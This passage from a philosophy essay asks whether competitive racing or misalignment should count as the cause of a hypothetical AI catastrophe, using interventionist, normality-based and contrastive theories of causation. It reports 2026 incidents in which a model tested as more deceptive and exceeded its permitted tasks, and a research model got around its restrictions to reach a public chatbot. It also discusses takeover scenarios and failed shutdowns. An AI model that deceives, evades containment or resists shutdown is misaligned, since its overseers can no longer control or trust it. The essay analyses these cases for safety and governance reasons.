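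Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, puts more weight on individual decisions. He writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", as well as on the societies that govern it. This is compatible with a structural explanation, but if companies in nearly the same position make very different choices, their position does not explain much.

### Whether "competition" is too vague to change

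Even if the race is separate from the catastrophe, "competition" may be too vague to set to a value. Some statisticians and epidemiologists object to causal claims about obesity for this reason. People can lose weight through exercise, surgery or illness, with different effects on how long they live, so there is no single answer to what would happen if they weighed less.

Competition has the same problem. We could reduce it by removing rivals, by giving one laboratory a longer lead or by making it less profitable to come first. These interventions might change the risk by different amounts or even in opposite directions. Proportionality doesn't help, because we can apply it only if we already know what it would mean for the general condition to be absent.

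The best reply is to replace "competition" with more specific variables, such as the number of rivals or the size of the leader's advantage. Woodward similarly mentions replacing the claim that being a raven causes blackness with claims about the genes that control pigment. Someone who says competition caused the catastrophe should be able to say which feature of the competition they mean.

An intervention on misalignment must be specified too. Setting M to 0 could mean giving the system exactly the intended goals, or only making it ask for permission more often. Either change might also affect whether anyone deploys it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes OpenAI having to choose between making a model more persistent with difficult tasks and keeping it from taking unsafe or unauthorised actions. A model that gives up sooner is worth less to customers,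 so correcting its misalignment might prevent a catastrophe partly by making it less tempting to release. Interventions on misalignment can therefore break Woodward's conditions too.

### Processes that do not depend on who does what

Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, resembles structural explanation. A RAAP tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Critch adds that persuading the whole group not to go may be easier than persuading one person.

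Critch tells three versions of the story of the automated companies. In one, managers' jobs are automated first, and in another, engineers' jobs are. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, whereas in the other two the companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow. Humans lose control in all three. Critch explains this by a feedback loop in which competition rewards fast production and eliminates slow production, whoever is doing it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, comments as tkgilbert that roles in a market explain such outcomes better than the actions of particular firms do.

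Critch's stories are invented, so they show what he thinks competition would do and are not evidence that it would. They do make the idea clear, though, and the second-laboratory case, in which a rival laboratory is the backup, is a very small RAAP.

Woodward's related idea is stability, which he also calls invariance and discusses in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997). A causal relation is more stable the more its background conditions can change without breaking it. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) uses an example from Lewis in which a letter of recommendation gets somebody a job, and the move for that job leads to a marriage and to descendants who would not otherwise have existed. The letter is a cause of the descendants' deaths, because they could not have died without being born, but almost any change along the way would have broken the connection.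 A shot through the heart at close range causes death under far more conditions.

Critch's robustness is a property of an outcome, while stability is a property of the relation between a cause and its effect. A catastrophe that would happen no matter what anyone changed would be perfectly robust, but it would have no causes under interventionism. For competition to be a stable cause, the catastrophe must still happen when we change who does what, but not when we remove the competition. Critch's three versions illustrate only the first condition. Automated companies might use up the farmland and water even without much competition, because people kept buying cheap goods.

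### Which cause is more stable

The basic case does not favour either factor, because the catastrophe occurs only when there is both competitive pressure and misalignment (C = R and M). Removing the pressure makes a difference only if the system is misaligned, and correcting the misalignment makes a difference only if there is pressure. Suppose that across many similar situations 90% of systems are misaligned and, independently, 50% of laboratories are under pressure. Pressure then makes a difference in 90% of situations and misalignment in 50%, so the link to catastrophe is more stable for pressure, the rarer factor.

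More realistic changes in the background affect the two factors differently:

| Change in the background | Does removing all competitive pressure prevent the catastrophe? | Does correcting the first system prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a different dangerous goal | Yes | Yes |
| The laboratory would deploy even without rivals | No | Yes |
| A rival is about to deploy a system with its own separate fault | Yes, if pressure is driving the rival too | No |

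The last row is biased against misalignment because it compares pressure on every laboratory with a fault in only one system. If we instead compare removing all the pressure with correcting every system, misalignment is probably the more stable cause. Laboratories have reasons besides rivalry to deploy a system, and a misaligned system would be dangerous whatever their reason for deploying it.

I would not put much weight on this result. Part of misalignment's advantage comes from an assumption built into the equations, that aligned systems never cause a catastrophe, which Critch questioned in his exchange with Christiano. The rest depends on how often laboratories would deploy without competitive pressure and how closely they follow that pressure when it exists.

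### What the companies did in 2026

A laboratory under pressure can withhold a finished system, although D = R implies that pressure always leads to deployment. OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. In the terms of the basic case, there was pressure and at least some misalignment, but no deployment.

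Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This suggests a better equation than D = R, in which a laboratory deploys a system if its measured faults are below some limit, and competitive pressure raises that limit. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that OpenAI had a limit, but we can't infer from it how much stricter the limit would have been without rivals. OpenAI had also already released GPT-6 Astra, so it still had a model to sell while it withheld the successor.

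OpenAI's training pause had begun a few days earlier. According to Mint, a research model that was supposed to stay offline got around its restrictions on September 20 and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools, until it had better safeguards.

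OpenAI resumed training on October 1, eleven days after the incident. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a separate review, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

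No incident prompted Anthropic's longer delay, which postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January to allow time to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller research projects continued.

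Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. But the post accepts that Anthropic postponed something, since the company mentioned the delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also cites Anthropic's decision to hold back another model, Mythos, from February to June, which may have set the company back more. Amodei said Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

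None of these decisions was a clean intervention on competitive pressure. The companies changed their own behaviour while still facing the same rivals and investors, so the decisions show at most what companies do under pressure. To learn what pressure causes, we would need to see how companies respond when something external lowers it.

The pressure may have eased at the same time. Security incidents in the summer and autumn gave every company a reason to be more careful, and in September the heads of several leading companies publicly called for slower development. If each company then expected its rivals to slow down, it had less to fear from waiting. We can't tell how much of the restraint came from companies resisting pressure and how much from the pressure easing. The pauses also gave the companies time to fix security flaws and move staff to safety work, so even a later fall in accidents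 would have several possible explanations.

The industry as a whole did not stop. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that the leading AI startups could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition stand in the way of a coordinated slowdown. Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for one, there were still no new laws.

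We would also expect this record from a RAAP. One company pauses, its competitors continue, and it later catches up. A delay that continued while a rival pulled ahead would be better evidence that pressure leaves companies a real choice. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. If a competitor has released a stronger model by then, Anthropic's decision whether to extend the delay will be better evidence than the original six-week delay was.

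## Selecting the abnormal condition

Under the but-for test and its successors, both competitive pressure and misalignment are causes in the basic case. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to state the rules people follow when they pick out one factor as the cause of a harm. They thought that courts do this much as everyone else does, by separating causes from "mere conditions".

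### Abnormal conditions and deliberate acts

Hart and Honoré begin with the factors without which the harm would not have happened. In their view, such a factor can be a cause if it is either an abnormal condition or a free and deliberate human act. Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law* that a condition is normal if it is "part of the usual state or mode of operation of the thing under inquiry". When an arsonist burns down a house, the fire needs oxygen, but houses always contain oxygen, so the arsonist's act is the cause. In a laboratory built to keep oxygen out, oxygen could be the cause of a fire.

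What is normal also depends on who is asking. Hart and Honoré imagine a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, because he expects rain and doesn't expect much from his government. The World Food Authority blames the government for failing to store food, because it compares India with other countries. In another example, a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips, since he has the ulcer all the time, while his doctor blames the ulcer, since most people can eat parsnips.

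People could disagree about the cause of an AI catastrophe in the same way. A safety engineer who has worked under competitive pressure for years may see that pressure as normal and blame the system's goals. An aviation regulator, who is used to new machines having faults and to manufacturers waiting for approval, may expect the system to have faults and blame the rush to deploy it.

An investigator can use the criterion about deliberate acts to decide where to stop tracing causes. Dray (1986), in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, gives the example of someone who knows a hurricane is coming and deliberately weakens the bracing of a neighbour's roof. When the roof collapses, we look past its weakness to the person who weakened it, and we are reluctant to trace the cause any further back.

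A later act can also replace an earlier one as the cause. In Hart and Honoré's example, A throws a lit cigarette into some bracken. The flames are about to die out when B, acting independently, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. B, not A, caused the forest fire. An unlikely coincidence can have the same effect. If A knocks B to the ground and a falling tree then kills B, A caused the bruises but not the death. But someone who leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York helps to cause its loss, even though the thief acted freely, because thieves often take advantage of unlocked cars.

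Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds that experimental psychology supports both criteria as descriptions of how people judge. The criteria can still lead to different conclusions in a particular case, and may do so in the AI case.

### Whether a laboratory under pressure acts freely

An investigator tracing the catastrophe backwards reaches the laboratory's decision to deploy before reaching the competitive pressure behind it. If the laboratory decided freely and deliberately, the deployment is the cause and the pressure is background, but if the pressure left it little choice, the investigator can trace the cause back to the pressure.

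Dray reports that Hart and Honoré treat an act as less than fully voluntary if it responds to a threat, fulfils a pressing obligation or is the only real choice in a difficult situation. He points out that deciding whether any of these conditions applies requires a value judgment. We are more willing to excuse someone who acted at gunpoint than someone who gave in to a frown, because more was at stake.

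For a laboratory, losing some customers by waiting is closer to the frown. Bankruptcy is a more serious threat, but it hardly justifies risking a catastrophe that the laboratory's own staff had warned about. A better excuse would be that a careless rival was about to cause something worse, but the laboratory would have to show that deploying its own system could have prevented it.

Obligations to investors are a weak excuse too. Dray imagines a driver who borrows a car after promising its owner to brake only at major intersections. If a pedestrian steps out in the middle of a block, the promise does not oblige the driver to run him over. Similarly, a promise to release a system by the end of the year would not oblige a laboratory to release one it knew to be dangerous.

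Whether the laboratory had only one real choice may depend on its position in the race. Dray discusses the historian N. A. Graebner, who argued that Mexico could only fight or capitulate in 1846, and that national honour ruled out capitulating. The United States could have increased the pressure, moderated its demands or let matters drift, so Graebner placed the whole cause of the Mexican War on the American side. A leading laboratory with plenty of money is more like the United States. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed its next model while competitors carried on, so both had more than one choice. A small company about to run out of money may have been more like Mexico.

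Even if pressure excuses the laboratory, the investigator still needs a point at which to stop tracing causes. Much of the pressure on one laboratory comes from its rivals' decisions, and each rival can offer the same excuse. If none of them acted freely, the investigator may trace the catastrophe back to the investors or governments that encouraged all of them.

The laboratory's knowledge also matters. If its directors chose to deploy the system but had no reason to suspect the misalignment, they did not deliberately deploy a dangerous system. The misalignment, as an abnormal condition, is then a stronger candidate for the cause than their decision to deploy.

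Hart and Honoré's criterion covers only human acts, so the AI system cannot play B's part in the bracken example, even though it acts after the laboratory does and pursues its own goals. Extending the criterion to AI would not necessarily help the laboratory. If developers already knew that such systems tended to misuse their access, the laboratory would be in the position of the car owner in New York.

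### Ranking worlds by how normal they are

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock turn the idea of abnormality into a formal rule. Halpern (2008) had illustrated the underlying idea in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* with a commuter who leaves work at 5:30 as usual but gets home ten minutes late because of bad traffic. Leaving at 5:20 might also have got him home on time, but people blame the traffic. When people imagine how an event could have been avoided, they tend to change what was unusual about it rather than what was routine.

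For Halpern and Hitchcock, a world is an assignment of a value to every endogenous variable. They rank worlds by normality, roughly as follows:

- One world is more normal than another if some variables have more typical values in it and none has a less typical value.
- If each world is more typical in a different respect, neither ranks above the other, unless there is a reason to give one respect more weight. The worlds are then incomparable, which is not the same as equally normal.
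- Variables that follow their equations count as behaving typically, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

Under the ranking, a factor counts as a cause only if its witness, the altered situation in which the outcome does not occur, is at least as normal as the actual world. The best cause is the one with the most normal witness. In the case of the match and the oxygen, the lit match is a cause of the fire because a world without it is at least as normal as the actual world. The oxygen is not a cause because a world without oxygen is much less normal.

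In the basic case, each world is a list of the values of R, M, D and C. The actual world is (1, 1, 1, 1). Removing the pressure gives (0, 1, 0, 0), and correcting the misalignment gives (1, 0, 1, 0). Deployment and catastrophe follow their equations in all three worlds, so the ranking depends only on which values of R and M are typical.

| Typical situation | World without pressure, compared with the actual one | World without misalignment, compared with the actual one | Result |
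|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, aligned systems | Less normal | More normal | Only misalignment is a cause |
| No pressure, misaligned systems | More normal | Less normal | Only pressure is a cause |
| No pressure, aligned systems | More normal | More normal | Both are causes, but neither ranks higher |
| Pressure, misaligned systems | Less normal | Less normal | Neither is a cause |

When both factors are abnormal, the witnesses are incomparable, because the world without pressure is better in one respect and the world without misalignment is better in the other. Halpern and Hitchcock also expect people to be less willing to call something a cause when another candidate ranks at least as high. Someone who thinks racing and misalignment were both serious departures from the norm may therefore be less inclined to blame either one than if it had been the only departure.

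The last row is harder to accept, because if racing and misalignment are both typical, the catastrophe has no cause in the model. An anonymous referee raised a similar worry with Halpern and Hitchcock, that their rule prevents a typical event from being a cause if its absence would have been atypical. Lipton makes the same kind of objection to Hart and Honoré. Old people normally die, and many of them die of pneumonia, but pneumonia still causes those deaths. A simple repair is to use normality only to rank causes, not to exclude them. Racing and misalignment would then both remain causes, but neither would rank above the other.

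In this table, the deployment counts as a cause exactly when the pressure does, because the definition that Halpern and Hitchcock use lets us suppose that there was no pressure while we test the deployment. This changes if a rule forbids deploying such systems even under pressure, since a world in which the laboratory is under pressure but does not deploy is then more normal than the actual one. If the pressure is typical, the deployment is now a cause and the pressure is not. Hart and Honoré's criterion implies the same when the laboratory acts freely.

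### Breaking a tie between two wrongs

We can sometimes compare two departures from the norm, as Halpern and Hitchcock do with another case from Hart and Honoré. Anne negligently spills petrol, Bob throws a cigarette into it, and a fire starts. If Bob was only careless, Anne's spill counts as a cause, but if he threw the cigarette maliciously, the law treats him, not her, as the cause.

To model this, Halpern and Hitchcock rank Bob's carelessness as more typical than Anne's negligence, and her negligence as more typical than malice. If Bob was careless, correcting Anne's fault leaves a careless Bob, which is more normal than the negligent Anne left by correcting his. Anne's negligence therefore has the more normal witness and is the better cause. If Bob was malicious, correcting Anne's fault leaves a malicious Bob, which is less normal than a negligent Anne, so his malice is the better cause.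 Anne's rank changes with Bob's state of mind, even though she does the same thing in both versions.

Their scale of culpability runs from reasonable conduct through negligence and recklessness to intended harm. It applies to people, so in the AI case it has to rank the directors' decision to give in to the pressure against the engineers' failure to prevent the misalignment, rather than the pressure against the misalignment. If the engineers had taken every reasonable precaution and the directors ignored their warnings, the directors' recklessness ranks higher. If the engineers had hidden a failed test from directors who were in an ordinary commercial hurry, the engineers' failure ranks higher. Investigators therefore have to find out who knew what before they can apply the scale.

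### Usual but wrong, expected but faulty

The word "normal" can describe what usually happens (a statistical norm) or what ought to happen (a prescriptive norm). Prescriptive norms include moral and legal rules, company policies, and standards of proper function. A heart or an engine can fail to meet a standard of proper function without having done anything wrong.

Racing can be statistically normal and prescriptively wrong. Misalignment has a similar double character. If present methods of training often produce systems with some unintended goals, it is what we should expect. But a misaligned system does not work as its developers meant it to. On those assumptions, the choice of norm gives four combinations:

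| | Misalignment judged by what usually happens (normal) | Misalignment judged by proper function (abnormal) |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing judged by what usually happens (normal)** | Neither is selected | Misalignment |
| **Racing judged by what developers ought to do (abnormal)** | Racing | Both are abnormal, so neither is selected |

We can get a single cause from this table only by judging racing and misalignment by different kinds of norm. Both are usual and neither ought to happen, so if we apply the same kind of norm to both, either neither is abnormal or both are. Someone who blames the race because "these systems always have flaws" excuses misalignment for being common but doesn't excuse racing, which is also common. Someone who blames the faulty system because "companies will always compete" does the reverse.

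Mixing the norms may be defensible. We might expect people to follow moral rules and machines only to perform as well as other machines. But this difference in standards needs an argument, and an engineer could reply that a product that can kill people should meet a higher standard than the average product.

The assumptions can also be wrong. Small misalignments may be common while the kind that leads to catastrophe is very rare. In that case, misalignment is abnormal by either norm, and judging both factors by what usually happens would select misalignment as the cause.

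What counts as usual also depends on what it is compared with. Dray describes how two English historians disagreed about the origins of the Second World War. A. J. P. Taylor compared Hitler's foreign policy with several centuries of European history, in which "powers will be powers", and found it normal for a country as strong as Germany. He thought the real cause was the other powers' failure either to keep Germany weak or to help it regain its natural place. Hugh Trevor-Roper found the same policy abnormal because he compared it with a shorter period, in which he thought international conduct had improved. Similarly, racing looks normal compared with the history of the software industry, but abnormal compared with industries that must prove their products safe before selling them.

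### When everyone races

Under the statistical reading, if only one laboratory in ten races, its haste is unusual and can be selected as the cause of a catastrophe. If all ten race, haste is normal and counts as a background condition. Recklessness would then be excused because it is widespread, even though the world is probably in more danger than when only one laboratory raced.

Lipton objects that the husband's ulcer would still explain his indigestion if most people had ulcers. He suggests that causes differ from mere conditions partly in making the outcome more likely. In an example from Hart and Honoré, a driver speeds for a while, slows down, and later collides with a lorry. If he had not sped, he would have reached the intersection at another moment and missed the lorry, but the speeding did not make a collision more likely, so it was not a cause of the accident. Racing that leads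 laboratories to deploy dangerous systems does make catastrophe more likely, even when everyone races. But so does misalignment, so Lipton's suggestion supports calling racing a cause but doesn't single it out as *the* cause.

A prescriptive norm also seems to solve the problem, because a rule still applies when people break it. The World Food Authority faulted the Indian government for not storing food, even though the government had never stored any. But in practice, common behaviour affects what people think is acceptable. Halpern and Hitchcock mention that schools once forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as if being left-handed were wrong because most people are right-handed. People could easily go from thinking that every laboratory races to thinking that laboratories should race.

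Halpern and Hitchcock also consider a neighbour who has agreed to water someone's flowers but is known to be unreliable. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood had asked them whether she could escape responsibility by becoming known for negligence. Their hunch is that she would be no less guilty, but that people would be less inclined to call her the cause of the flowers' death and would partly blame the owner for relying on her. After an AI catastrophe, people might similarly shift some causal responsibility from laboratories with a reputation for recklessness to the governments that trusted them.

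A prescriptive norm can help with selection only if investigators can tell whether a laboratory broke it before they decide what caused the catastrophe. Halpern and Hitchcock note that a rule like "don't cause problems" does not meet this requirement, and a rule against causing catastrophes would fail for the same reason. A rule against deploying a system before outsiders have tested it would work, because investigators can check whether the laboratory waited for the tests.

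### The argument about slowing down in 2026

It is hard to say whether there was a prescriptive norm against racing in 2026, but racing was certainly usual. NDTV cites a Nikkei count that ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September. It adds that the major American laboratories launched or updated at least ten to twelve models and variants that month. These frequent releases show how unusual it would have been to stop, though they don't prove that anyone cut safety work.

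Many people in the industry wanted it to slow down, but Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and the employees' *Pacing the Frontier* letter called for companies and governments to act together. Saying that a laboratory does wrong by continuing while its rivals do is a different and stronger claim. Anthropic's safety policy reflects this distinction by recommending measures for the whole industry that the company will not commit to following alone.

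If a norm requires each laboratory to slow down only when the others do, and nobody else slows down, the laboratory that deploys the fatal system has broken no rule, and racing once again counts as normal. The failure to reach an agreement is still abnormal, but it is an omission, and philosophers disagree about whether omissions can be causes. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that they can, while Lewis accepted that they can. For Sarah McGrath, it depends on what people were supposed to do, so a neighbour's failure to water the flowers can cause their death if she had promised to water them. On McGrath's view, a government's failure to organise a slowdown would be a cause if organising one was its job.

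President Trump asserted the opposite norm. According to NDTV, he told AI leaders that American laboratories should not slow down, because "whoever wins AI, wins". His main worry was that China would get ahead. Anyone who accepts this norm thinks racing is both usual and right, and so sees misalignment as the only abnormal factor. A supporter of the president and a signatory of the letter could agree about every equation in the basic case and still name different causes.

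The dispute was still unresolved in late November. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay show that companies sometimes held back, but each was following its own standards, and neither had accepted a general duty to stop. The norm against racing was therefore contested, whereas hardly anyone would defend a system that pursues goals its developers reject. This makes misalignment a somewhat stronger candidate for the abnormal condition, but only because people agree more about how AI systems should behave than about how their developers should. If governments later adopt a binding rule against racing, it would be unfair to use that rule to decide what was abnormal in 2026.

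### Whether normality belongs in a theory of causation

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, object to building normality into the theory of causation. An event can be normal by one standard and abnormal by another, so the theory needs a way to choose between standards, and that choice seems to depend on our interests. For example, the catastrophe is the same in every cell of the two-by-two table, but what counts as a cause differs between cells. If causation is part of the world, it should not depend on our expectations about the events.

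Halpern and Hitchcock introduced normality partly to deal with cases that have the same equations but seem to have different causes. In one of them, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote. The man survives. The equation is:

S = (not P) or A

Here S is survival, P is poison and A is antidote. This case has the same form as a forest fire started by either lightning or a match. Under the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition, the antidote therefore counts as a cause of survival, because survival would have depended on it if there had been poison. Ranking the worlds avoids this result, because the world with poison and no antidote is incomparable with the actual one.

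But there is a way to avoid it without normality. Let N mean that the antidote neutralises some poison:

N = P and A; S = (not P) or N

N is actually 0 because there was no poison to neutralise. If we suppose there was poison but keep N at 0, the man dies even with the antidote, so the antidote fails the sufficiency condition and is not a cause. Halpern accepts that adding variables can often replace the appeal to normality in this way, which supports the view that some of these examples only needed a better model.

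In *Causal Models and Default*, Nappo (2016) argues that normality rankings are unclear, face counterexamples and sometimes predict conflicting intuitions where people's causal judgments are firm. Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Joseph Y. Halpern, Actual Causality*, complain that Halpern's discussion of normality compromises the basic counterfactual idea behind his definition.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that critics should look for objectivity in the equations. Actual causation, they argue, is a more specialised notion that people use after the event to assign responsibility, so it may reasonably depend on norms. They cite a suggestion by Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe that such judgments help us find suitable targets for correction. We normally want to repair faulty brakes rather than remove the engine, though either would have prevented the crash.

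Ordinary usage gives this reply some support. *Following the FAD* reports that definitions based only on structure fit people's causal judgments poorly, and that definitions with some account of normality do better. However, *Invariance and Causation by Absence* (Blanchard 2021) treats it as an open empirical question how much normality contributes to judgments about absences, compared with factors such as the stability of the causal relation. Some philosophers still include normality in their theories. According to *How to trace a causal process* (Gallow 2023), we can trace a causal process only after separating default states from departures from them.

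Better models can't replace normality in the basic case. Even if we add intermediate variables, the catastrophe still depends on both pressure and misalignment, provided the new model keeps the old relations among them, so both factors still pass the but-for test. Defenders of Blanchard and Schaffer's view can accept this and say that a theory of causation doesn't have to choose between the two. Halpern and Hitchcock would use norms to choose, but then the argument is about the norms. A person who says that racing was *the* cause has to show that the laboratory should not have been racing, not just that the catastrophe would not have happened without the race.

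## How the choice of contrast decides the cause

An engineer who blames an AI catastrophe on the system's goals may be comparing the case with other hurried releases that did no harm. A regulator who blames the rush to deploy may be comparing it with other faulty systems that stayed in the laboratory until they were tested. Some philosophers think every causal claim involves a comparison like this, even when the speaker doesn't state it.

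### Four things instead of two

In 2005 the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argued that causation relates four things, whereas most theories say it relates only a cause and an effect. On his view, a full causal claim has the form "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*", where c and e actually happened and c* and e* are alternatives, or contrasts, that did not. The claim is true, roughly, if e* would have happened had c* happened. Schaffer's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003), gives the example of Pam, who breaks a window with a rock. Her throwing the rock rather than a pebble caused the window to shatter rather than crack, if a pebble would only have cracked it.

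Schaffer was building on work from the 1970s by Fred Dretske, who pointed out that stressing a different word can change what a causal sentence claims. "Socrates' drinking *hemlock* at dusk caused his death" sounds true, because wine would not have killed him, but "Socrates' drinking hemlock *at dusk* caused his death" sounds false, because hemlock at dawn would also have killed him. In the AI case, stressing "rushed" in "the rushed release of a misaligned system" contrasts the release with holding the system back, while stressing "misaligned" contrasts it with releasing an aligned system. Unlike the two sentences about Socrates, both versions give a true causal claim in the basic case.

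Hitchcock added a puzzle in 1996 about someone who smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. Moderate smoking causes cancer compared with not smoking, but helps prevent it compared with heavy smoking. Hitchcock concluded that the question of whether moderate smoking causes cancer has no answer until we name the alternative. Competitive pressure also comes in degrees. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% without competitive pressure, 10% under moderate pressure and 40% under intense pressure. Moderate pressure then adds 8 percentage points to the risk compared with no pressure, but removes 30 compared with intense pressure.

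The effect needs a contrast, just as the cause does, because the effect at one link in a causal chain is the cause at the next. This gives Schaffer a new answer to the case of the dog that bites a terrorist's right hand. Montminy and Russo (2015) criticise his theory in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism* but explain this answer clearly. The bite caused the terrorist to press the button with his left hand rather than his right. Pressing it with his left hand rather than walking away caused the explosion. The two claims contrast the left-handed press with different alternatives, so they don't form a chain. The argument that haste caused the catastrophe changes the contrast in the same way if haste only determined which dangerous goal the system acquired.

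### Comparison classes

In *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988), Germund Hesslow argued that when we ask for the cause of an event, we usually want to explain a difference between the thing it happened to and some comparison class, which may be other things of the same kind or the same thing at other times. We select the factor that accounts for the difference. A factor that both sides share can't account for it. Oxygen, for example, surrounds the houses that don't burn as well as the one that does.

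Phenylketonuria, an inherited disease, shows how the choice of contrast decides the cause when two conditions are both necessary. Children who have it can't properly break down phenylalanine, which is present in most protein, so an ordinary diet can severely damage their brains. If we compare an affected child with healthy children who eat the same ordinary diet, the cause of the damage is the gene. If we compare her with children who have the same gene but have eaten a special diet since soon after birth, the cause is her ordinary diet. A geneticist and a dietician could give these two answers without disagreeing.

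If we compare an AI catastrophe with the many models that companies released in quick succession in 2026 without disaster, the difference that stands out is the dangerous goals of the system that caused it. If we compare it with misaligned systems like GPT-6.1 Astra, which did no harm because their developers held them back, the difference is the decision to deploy. Competitive pressure does not distinguish the catastrophe from Astra, because OpenAI was under pressure too. To select pressure as the cause, we would need to compare the catastrophe with misaligned systems whose developers had no rivals to fear, and there may be none at the frontier of AI.

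### The contrasts in the AI case

The first four rows of this table compare the catastrophe in the basic case with other ways things could have gone. The last two rows change the contrast on the effect side and need two assumptions that the basic equations don't contain. One is that a laboratory without rivals would have released the same misaligned system five years later. The other is that a working emergency shutdown would have stopped the system in time.

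| Alternative | Outcome in the alternative | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same rushed release, but of an aligned system | No catastrophe | Misalignment |
| The same misaligned system, held back for further testing because nobody was racing | No catastrophe | Competitive pressure |
| No race, and an aligned system | No catastrophe | Either one, so the comparison doesn't choose |
| A rival deploys an equally misaligned system first | Catastrophe | Neither |
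| The same misaligned system, released five years later because nobody was racing | A takeover five years later | Competitive pressure |
| The same rushed release of the same system, with a working shutdown | A contained incident | The lack of a shutdown |

The excuse that someone else would have deployed the system relies on the comparison in the fourth row. Both sides of that comparison include pressure, misalignment and the catastrophe, so the only difference left to explain is whose system did the damage. A laboratory that offers this excuse has chosen the comparison that suits it and has not addressed the first two rows.

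In the fifth row, misalignment doesn't count as the cause because an aligned system would have led to no takeover at all, rather than a takeover *five years later*. Someone who thinks alignment was hopeless might still say that racing caused the catastrophe, and mean only that racing brought it forward. That is a serious charge, since five years of life for everyone is worth a great deal, but it is less serious than causing a takeover that would otherwise never have happened.

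Specifying a contrast for the effect also resolves the case of the power cut that delays the release by an hour. The power cut causes the catastrophe to happen at noon rather than at eleven, but it doesn't cause a catastrophe to happen rather than none.

The last row introduces a factor that neither side had mentioned, the lack of a working shutdown. If we ask why there was a takeover rather than an incident that engineers contained within hours, we can't answer by citing the misalignment or the pressure, because removing either would have prevented the incident as well. Pressure is relevant only if it was the reason the laboratory had no working shutdown.

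### What people still disagree about

Once the engineer and the regulator state their comparisons, each can accept the other's claim. Some of the disagreement between Critch and Christiano may also come from using different comparisons, but they may still disagree about whether the alternatives were real possibilities.

If nobody knew how to align such a system, the engineer is comparing the catastrophe with the release of an aligned system that nobody could have built. If the directors would have lost control of the company as soon as they hesitated, the regulator's alternative is doubtful too. Investigators could look for evidence on both points by checking whether other laboratories had aligned similar systems and reading what the board and investors wrote to each other that month.

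The answer also depends on whose options we mean. On the day of the release, the directors could wait but could not choose an aligned system. A year earlier, the engineers could choose a different training method but probably had no say over the release date. We may therefore learn something about the engineers' choices, but very little about the directors', from a comparison with an aligned release.

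People who agree on all the causal facts can still disagree about which alternative somebody ought to have taken. Suppose the laboratory could have prevented the catastrophe either by spending another year on alignment or by cancelling the system. A critic who thinks it owed the public a safe product will compare what happened with the extra year of alignment work, while one who thinks nobody should build such systems will compare it with cancellation.

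### Blame and the lawful alternative

In *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, Schaffer (2011) argues that courts already use a contrast when they decide whether a breach of duty caused harm. They imagine lawful conduct in place of the defendant's act, rather than simply imagining the act away, and compare the harm with the better outcome the plaintiff would have had. Schaffer wants lawyers to ask whether, "if the defendant had acted lawfully, the plaintiff would have met a better fate".

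If a driver swerves into oncoming traffic, we get the same answer whether we compare what he did with staying in his lane or with not driving at all. But *Damages for Privileged Harm* points out that some defendants would have done some harm even if they had acted lawfully, and in those cases the two comparisons give different answers.

Suppose the law requires three months of outside testing before a laboratory releases a powerful system, and the laboratory skips it. If the tests would have found the misalignment and stopped the release, the breach caused the catastrophe. If the testers would have missed it, the laboratory would have lawfully released the same system three months later, and the breach only made the catastrophe happen earlier. Even then, the deployment would be a cause, since the catastrophe would not have happened without it. So a laboratory can cause a catastrophe even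 when its wrongdoing does not.

Contrasts also help with omissions, such as the safety work left undone on the haste route. When a gardener lets the flowers die, Schaffer treats what the gardener actually did as the cause. His watching television rather than watering the flowers caused them to wilt rather than blossom. Similarly, the researchers' spending the spring on a product launch rather than on alignment could have caused the system to be misaligned rather than aligned.

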